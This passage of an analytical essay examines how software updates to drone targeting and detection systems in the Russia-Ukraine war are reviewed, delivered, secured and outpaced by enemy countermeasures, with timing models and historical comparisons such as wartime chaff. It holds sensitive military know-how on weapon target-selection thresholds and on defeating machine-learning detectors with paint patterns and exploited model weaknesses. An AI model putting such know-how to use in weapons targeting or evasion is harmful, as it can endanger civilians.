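| Retraining on striped trucks, when trucks were already targets | Probably none, if tests show no new kinds of error |
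| Lowering the confidence threshold | Depends on how many more civilian vehicles the drone would select |
| Adding a new category of target, such as propane tanks | Probably yes |
| Letting software choose targets that an operator used to choose | Yes |

The size of a software change is a poor measure of its risk to civilians. Lowering the threshold changes a single number, but it could endanger far more civilians than retraining every weight in the model.

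The effects of small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles by 10 percent, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original, although no single increase looks serious. Comparing each new version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, rather than with the version just before it, would reveal the drift.

These rules mostly don't apply to a radar that only warns people, because it is not a weapon. But if the radar sends its reports straight to an automatic gun, its software becomes part of a weapon system, and retraining its classifier could change what the gun fires at.

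### Delivering an update

Delivery is easiest for equipment with a permanent connection. Zvook's developers upgrade its microphone stations remotely, so every station can recognise a new drone soon after the software is ready. Moving platforms can also receive updates. Lockheed Martin says it has sent real-time software updates to deployed US Navy ships. Henley's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes an American test in which a surveillance plane over Texas recorded radar signals and sent them to Florida by satellite. The plane received a new threat database the same way and loaded it in flight.

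A small attack drone usually gets its software before launch, from the factory or from a technician with a cable. If a unit holds 30 days' supply and uses the oldest drones first, a new version that arrives only in new drones won't fly for a month. Technicians at the front could update the stored drones sooner, but they would have to open the crates, and a failed installation can leave a drone useless.

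An enemy can jam the link that carries the update. Koslov told C4ISRNet (2023) that the US Air Force needs backup routes for sending new data and a way to track who has it. Without that tracking, units end up with different versions and may not realise it.

When units run different versions of the software, their scores may not be comparable. The same truck might score 0.6 in one version and 0.75 in the next, so a shared network with a single threshold would treat identical sightings differently. Failures also become harder to interpret. If a crew reports that its drones still miss striped trucks, the developers may waste days on a problem they fixed in a version the crew never installed. Recording the version number with every report prevents this.

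An enemy could also try to send the drone its own update. The standard protection is a digital signature. The developer calculates the signature from the update file and a secret key, and the drone checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes the file, the check fails. Capturing a drone doesn't help a forger, because the public key can check signatures but not create them. The drone also has to refuse versions older than the one it has. Otherwise the enemy could reinstall an old version that has a genuine signature but a known weakness.

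Signatures don't help if the enemy gets into the system that sends out genuine instructions. In February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers entered the management network of the satellite internet company Viasat and used legitimate management commands to overwrite the memory of tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. An intruder who gained access to a drone maker's signing key could do something similar, or quietly install a model with a hidden weakness. A signature also doesn't show that a model is any good, because a developer who has trained it on decoys by mistake will still sign it.

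### Checking that it worked

Developers can measure the effect of an update by running the old and new versions on the same video. Comparing results from before and after the update can mislead, because the weather, the season and the enemy's methods may have changed too. Suppose the video shows 1,000 targets, of which both versions find 600, only the new version finds 110, only the old one finds 40, and neither finds the rest. The update has raised the detection rate from 64 to 71 per cent, but the developers should look at the 40 targets that only the old version found, in case most of them are the same type of vehicle.

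This is practical for video that arrives at a server. A drone's small computer may not have room for two models, and recorded video can't show how a different decision early in an attack would have changed the rest of the flight.

The upgrade of IRIS, a drone-detection radar made by the Dutch company Robin Radar, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge an update. On 8 September 2025, Robin Radar (2025) announced that new software had raised the radar's "instrumented" range from 5 to 12 kilometres without changing the hardware. The company developed and tested the new mode on radars in Ukraine, using direct feedback from operators. It said this feedback had let it finish in record time, but did not say how long the work took.

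Instrumented range is the greatest distance at which a radar is set up to process echoes. It isn't the distance at which the radar will find a particular drone. For the same drone, the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the echo from 12 kilometres is weaker than the one from 5 by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{12}{5}\right)^4 \approx 33$$

Software can recover some of this loss by adding up echoes for longer, which leaves less time to watch other parts of the sky. Large drones may also have been detectable beyond 5 kilometres all along, but the old software did not report them. A drone that reflects 33 times as much energy as a smaller one returns as strong an echo from 12 kilometres as the smaller one does from 5. That explanation would fit Robin's description of the mode, which is meant for Shaheds and other fixed-wing drones. Operators can switch between the two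 ranges in minutes, which suggests that the longer range has some disadvantage.

If the radar does find Shaheds at 12 kilometres, defenders gain considerable time. A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes four minutes to cover that distance, compared with 100 seconds for 5 kilometres. TNO (2026) later made the more modest claim that IRIS covers the layer from 2 to 7 kilometres, and again described 12 kilometres as the instrumented range of the long-range mode. Neither announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate at 12 kilometres.

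## Why faster updates also make systems obsolete sooner

A successful update gives the enemy a reason to change its countermeasure. If drones start hitting striped trucks again, Russian crews can repaint them, and software trained to recognize the stripes loses much of its value. An army that speeds up its updates may therefore replace its software more often without finding more targets.

### A simple timing model

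The figures in this model are invented. A detector with current software has an accuracy of 0.90, meaning that it finds 90 per cent of targets. The enemy changes its countermeasure every $T$ days, and each change lowers accuracy by $d$ until corrected software reaches the field $L$ days later. The detector therefore works badly for $L$ days in every $T$, and its average loss of accuracy is

$$d\times\frac{L}{T}$$

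as long as $L$ is below $T$. If the update cycle is any longer, each correction arrives after the enemy has moved on, and the detector loses the full $d$ all the time.

| Case | $T$ | $L$ | $d$ | Average accuracy | Days each version works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 46 |
| Developers update twice as fast | 60 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 53 |
| Enemy then changes twice as often | 30 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 23 |
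| Slow updates, but a small drop | 60 | 14 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 46 |

Halving the update cycle helps until the enemy also doubles its pace, and then accuracy returns to 0.81. Each version of the software then works for 23 days instead of 46, and the developers have to produce about 12 versions a year instead of six. The enemy also has to repaint twice as often, so the faster pace favours whichever side can make its changes with fewer resources.

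When $d$ is 0.03, about the size of the 3 per cent drop reported in Ukraine's acoustic network, the average loss is less than one percentage point, and halving the update cycle would recover less than half a point. If the reported figure is right, the network had little to gain from faster updates against that kind of change.

Halving $d$ raises the average as much as halving $L$, but it also limits the damage if the enemy speeds up. If the enemy starts changing its countermeasure every week, a detector with a seven-day update cycle and a drop of 0.40 stays at 0.50, while one with a 14-day cycle and a drop of 0.20 stays at 0.70. Adversarial training or a second sensor might produce the smaller drop, but would reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat. In the starting case, halving $d$ would be worth it if it lowered ordinary accuracy by less than about five points.

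The enemy's timetable is fixed in the model, which is probably wrong. An enemy may start work on a new disguise only when the old one stops working. If it then needs 46 days, $T$ is $L+46$. Cutting $L$ from 14 days to 7 also cuts $T$ from 60 to 53, so the next countermeasure arrives a day sooner for every day the developers save. Average accuracy still rises to about 0.85, so the faster update is worth having.

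The model also gives every day equal weight, but an enemy can save its most important movements for the days when the detector works badly. If half its trucks move during those 14 days, the detector finds only 70 per cent of them overall, not 81. The model also leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that every update fully restores accuracy and every new countermeasure reduces it by the same amount.

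An update can't help if soldiers have already given up on the weapon. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told reporters that troops will try a failing weapon three times and "then they just throw it aside", according to The Washington Post.

### How long the cycles last in Ukraine

Most published cycle lengths are estimates by officials and analysts, and they cover different things. Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) gave the French Senate an average in *The Drone War*. The think tank CEPA collected mid-2025 estimates by drone specialist Samuel Bendett and war correspondent David Kirichenko. Theatrum Belli's *Drones, épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* repeats a range from a European Parliament report.

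In *Time Domain* (2026), Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who now chairs a defence company, describes how Ukrainian units improve their equipment. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave Congress the shortest estimate in March 2024, as quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024).

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Time |
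|---|---|---|
| Patt | Peak performance of a new weapon | About 2 weeks |
| Le Gleut and colleagues | From a new technology to the enemy's countermeasure | 6 weeks on average |
| Honcharuk | A unit's improvements to its next batch of equipment | About 6 weeks |
| Bendett | Development of new drones and defences | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Kirichenko | Adaptation and countermeasure | Usually a few months, sometimes weeks |
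| European Parliament | Ukrainian innovation cycle | 3 to 6 months |

The six-week average appears in three sources but is probably a single estimate. The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) repeated it from the French parliamentary analysis, and a French National Assembly committee record gives the same figure. Honcharuk's six-week figure is separate, but it measures how fast a unit improves its own equipment, not how fast the enemy responds.

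An average of this kind can also be too short because it leaves out technologies that the enemy has not yet countered. Suppose the enemy counters nine new technologies after six weeks each, while a tenth still works after 100 weeks. Including the tenth already raises the average from six weeks to more than 15.

The most detailed evidence concerns satellite-guided weapons. They don't use machine-learning detectors, but Ukraine recorded how their performance changed over time. The Washington Post obtained the confidential assessments in 2024. They cover JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one:

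| 2023 | What happened to JDAM |
|---|---|
| February | Ukraine began using it |
| Within weeks | Jamming lowered the success rate, with misses from 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres |
| May | The United States and manufacturers delivered a more resistant version |
| July | Hit rates reached their lowest point after Russia added countermeasures |

The improved version arrived about three months after the weapon's debut, and Russia took only about two more months to reduce the weapon's hit rate to its lowest point. The hit rate was still above 60 per cent for much of the year, so the update was clearly worth delivering, although its full benefit didn't last.

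Estimates differ on how fast the Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, lost its accuracy. Patt told Congress that its success rate fell from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks. In the Ukrainian assessment, the rate fell from over 50 to under 10 per cent over several months of 2023. That assessment is based on direct observation, but it warns that crews fired far fewer shells later on and that nobody saw where many of them landed. The Japan Times (2024) report of the decline isn't a third measurement, because it draws on the same confidential Ukrainian research.

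Patt's two-week peak is a poor general rule. Ukraine received the GBU-39, a small guided bomb dropped from aircraft, in November 2023. In assessments that ran until April 2024, nearly 90 per cent of the bombs hit their targets.

None of these figures gives $L$ for a detector. Honcharuk cites an Atlantic Council paper which found that Ukraine updates drone software every two weeks, but that is the interval between releases, and a release may correct a problem that crews reported two months earlier. Honcharuk contrasts the two weeks with the 15 to 20 months that NATO takes to review its doctrine. NATO's software updates would be a fairer comparison, because doctrine is a written document.

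### Software, hardware and tactics

Software can usually be changed faster than equipment. Weekly updates alter how drones behave, according to La Grande Conversation's *Après l’obus, le drone* (2026). Tactics can change even faster, because a new tactic may require only an order.

Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, told The Canadian Press that Russia put its drones out of reach of Ukraine's heavy machine guns by flying them 400 metres higher. A software update could not have extended the guns' range.

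Fog gave Russia a similar advantage in autumn 2025. Most Ukrainian drones had ordinary cameras, so Russian vehicles moved when fog hid them. In early November they broke through the lines around Pokrovsk. Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras to a significant share of its small drones. According to Institute for the Study of War figures cited by CEPA, Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day in early December and fell to about 10 by the end of the month.

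CEPA credits the cameras for the reversal. The timing fits, but the figures don't separate the cameras' effect from changes in the weather or Russia's heavy losses that month. Russia's tactic required waiting for fog, while Ukraine had to install new hardware on many drones to respond.

Hardware changes tend to take longest, but they are hard to counter with software. Russia's jet-powered drones fly too fast for most of the cheap interceptor drones that Ukraine built to ram propeller-driven Shaheds. Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine offered grants of up to €150,000 each to support 12 technologies for interceptors that reach at least 450 kilometres an hour, and that it had four new systems in field tests by late August 2026.

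Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reported on 3 December that Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones had risen from 50–60 per cent in early summer to 77.4 per cent. At August's rate of about 2,500 launches a month, a rise from 55 to 77.4 per cent would mean about 560 more interceptions a month. The 77.4 per cent figure covers all of Ukraine's air defences, including missiles and aircraft, so it doesn't show how much the new interceptors or better software contributed.

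Fibre-optic drones have stayed useful for longer. Russia began using them in mid-2024 to get around jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) reports that their range grew from about 7 kilometres in early spring 2025 to about 20 that summer. Ukraine can still put nets over roads or shoot the drones down.

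An army that releases software every two weeks may therefore still need months to adapt when enemy aircraft use a new engine or fly at a new altitude. The enemy has good reason to make such changes once the army's retrained models start to recognize repainted aircraft.

### Stockpiles that age unopened

A drone can become less useful while it is in storage. If the enemy develops a new countermeasure every six weeks, a drone stored for a year will come out to face eight or nine that didn't exist when it went in. Technicians can update its software, but an update can't add a thermal camera or a radio that works on different frequencies.

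Kazocins warned NATO countries against buying large numbers of Ukraine's best current drones and storing them for a war with Russia. He said that what works today may not work in six or eight weeks. Le Gleut and colleagues recommend that France reserve factory capacity for wartime rather than prioritize stockpiles.

Even with reserved capacity, factories need time to meet demand at the start of a war. Le Gleut and colleagues report that Ukraine uses nearly 15,000 drones a day, while France has only a few thousand systems. If an army used drones at Ukraine's rate and its factories took 60 days to increase output steadily from zero to that rate, it would need 450,000 stored drones to cover the shortfall. Even a much smaller war would require a substantial stockpile.

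Systems also rarely become completely obsolete. Oleksii Kolesnyk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Euromaidan Press that one solution does not replace another, and Ukraine kept its radio-controlled drones after fibre-optic ones arrived. An old drone may still work where the enemy has no jammer, or force the enemy to keep using jammers it would otherwise move elsewhere.

Some old weapons remain useful because they have little for an enemy to interfere with. In January 2024, Ukraine's military command asked its allies for M26 rockets, which scatter small explosives over an area and have no guidance to jam. They are much less precise than guided rockets, but new jammers do not make them less accurate.

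An army could store motors, airframes and explosives, which change slowly, and fit the radio, camera and computer shortly before use. Honcharuk similarly recommends buying modular systems that engineers can modify within a week. This approach works only if the replacement parts fit and electronics factories can make enough of them, so it moves part of the supply problem to those factories.

### How each use helps the enemy

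Developers can train software to recognize a new disguise only after it appears, so each use of a countermeasure helps make it obsolete. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a drone fleet's developers need 400 sightings of a new paint pattern and then ten days to retrain, test and deliver the software. The drones sight a tenth of the painted trucks each day.

| Trucks painted at once | Sightings per day | Days until the update | Sightings before the update |
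|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 110 | 440 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 | 1,400 |

The pattern on 1,000 trucks becomes obsolete almost eight times sooner, but drones encounter it more than three times as often before the update arrives. A countermeasure that becomes obsolete quickly therefore hasn't necessarily failed. If the paint works, its owner gains more by preparing many trucks and revealing them together than by introducing a few at a time.

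Synthetic training pictures weaken both approaches. If the developers can generate what they need from four real sightings, the small group gets about 44 sightings before the update and the large group about 1,000. The large group still does better because the update takes ten days of work either way.

Whether repainting takes less work than retraining depends on how many trucks and drones each side has to change. Suppose painting a truck takes four hours of work. For the other side, labelling 3,000 pictures takes 25 hours, training and testing take 175, and installing the software takes ten minutes for each of 10,000 stored drones. The update then takes about 1,870 hours, as much work as repainting 467 trucks. Repainting 100 trucks would take far less work than the update, while repainting 1,000 would take about twice as much.

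In this example, most of the labor for the update goes into opening crates. If the developers could send the software over a network, their 200 hours would equal the work of painting only 50 trucks. But an engineer's hour may be harder to replace than a painter's, and a small team of developers can become a bottleneck even when computing is cheap.

The same comparison applies to hardware, such as Russia's larger navigation antennas and the extra jammers that Ukraine needs to counter them.

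### Holding a countermeasure back

An army can also save a countermeasure for the battle where it matters most. Britain did this in the Second World War with chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar. A strip reflects especially strongly when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength. Germany's Würzburg radars, which directed anti-aircraft guns and night fighters, had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long could fill their screens with false echoes.

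Britain had the strips ready in 1942, but its commanders feared that Germany would copy them and jam British radar. Germany had already developed the same countermeasure and held it back for much the same reason.

The Royal Air Force (RAF) first used chaff over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It sent 791 bombers and lost 12, or 1.5 per cent. It had lost about 6 per cent on earlier raids on the city, a rate that would have meant losing about 47 bombers that night. If chaff accounts for the whole difference, it saved about 35 bombers. By then, Britain was acquiring radars that chaff affected less, and Germany had fewer bombers available to attack Britain.

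Germany first changed its tactics, sending more fighters to hunt by eye over the target, where fires and searchlights lit up the bombers. It then used a new night-fighter radar, the SN-2, with much longer waves that the existing strips hardly affected. In July 1944 a German crew mistakenly landed a fighter carrying an SN-2 in England, and the British responded with longer strips.

The choice facing Britain can be written as a simple comparison. Using a countermeasure now is worthwhile if

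$$g\,L_e > c\,L_o$$

where $g$ is the daily gain from using it, $L_e$ is the number of days the enemy needs to adapt, $c$ is the daily damage from an enemy copy, and $L_o$ is the number of days the user's own side needs to protect itself. In 1942, British commanders thought the right-hand side was too large. New radars reduced $L_o$, and the weaker German bomber force reduced $c$. The comparison leaves out the cost of waiting, which for Britain included bombers that chaff might have saved.

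Waiting to exploit a weakness is riskier when the enemy's software changes often. Suppose an army finds a weakness in the model on a captured drone, and each update has a 20 per cent chance of removing it by accident. The weakness has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving for six months if updates come every two weeks, compared with 64 per cent if they come every three months. Fast updates can therefore push an army to use a countermeasure before it has enough trucks or drones to get the most from it.

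Chaff was easier to save for later use because it exploited the way metal reflects radio waves, and changing a radar's wavelength required new hardware. A smoke screen or a convincing heated decoy may also stay useful through many software updates, whereas a computed pattern that depends on one version of a model may not.

### Can either side stay ahead?

Clark, Crone and Patt argue in *The Quick and the Dead* that a force which adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with superior firepower. Their example is the Black Sea, where Ukrainian teams used data from each attack to change the hulls, explosives and autonomy of their naval drones. This small force kept Russia's fleet out of open water without having any weapon that Russia couldn't counter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* also credits continuing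 innovation with reversing recent Russian gains by June 2026.

Honcharuk (2026), in *Winning Time*, points to Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, which have about 2.5 per cent of the country's military personnel but accounted for roughly a third of Russian losses over the past year. These figures don't isolate the effect of adapting quickly, because the units specialise in drones, which cause most of the losses on both sides. They would probably outperform an average unit even if they adapted no faster. Honcharuk also advised the forces' first commander.

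The best counterargument, which Honcharuk acknowledges, is that a slower side can compensate with numbers. In the timing model, halving the update cycle lowers the share of trucks that escape detection from 19.3 to 14.7 per cent. If every detected truck is destroyed, the enemy can get the same number through by sending 32 per cent more. Whether it can do so for long depends on its factories and drivers, which the model does not include.

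Russia can also copy what works. Ryan, in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies*, calls the Russians "fast followers" who can quickly scale up production of their answers to Ukrainian changes. Even if a Ukrainian unit finds a solution first, Russia may field more copies of its answer than the unit has of the original.

Some evidence suggests that the two sides' speeds are converging. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) concludes that both have learned how to learn and are applying lessons increasingly quickly. Bryan Clark, who co-wrote *The Quick and the Dead*, said in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026) that Ukraine had adapted faster but that both sides were now in an "adaptation competition". If both halve their cycles, $L/T$ stays the same, and neither finds more targets despite the extra work.

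The race could also slow down because each new paint pattern adds variety to the training data, so the next one may do less damage. If $d$ starts at 0.40 and shrinks by a quarter each round, it falls to 0.04 after eight rounds. With a 14-day update cycle and a new pattern every 60 days, the average loss would then be under one percentage point, and repainting would hardly be worth the effort.

That argument works only while the enemy keeps making the same kind of change. A detector that has learned every plausible paint scheme still can't see through fog with an ordinary camera, so the enemy can exploit a new weakness and make $d$ large again. This fits Muchitsch's account, in which Ukraine erodes the advantage from each Russian weapon within months and Russia then introduces another.
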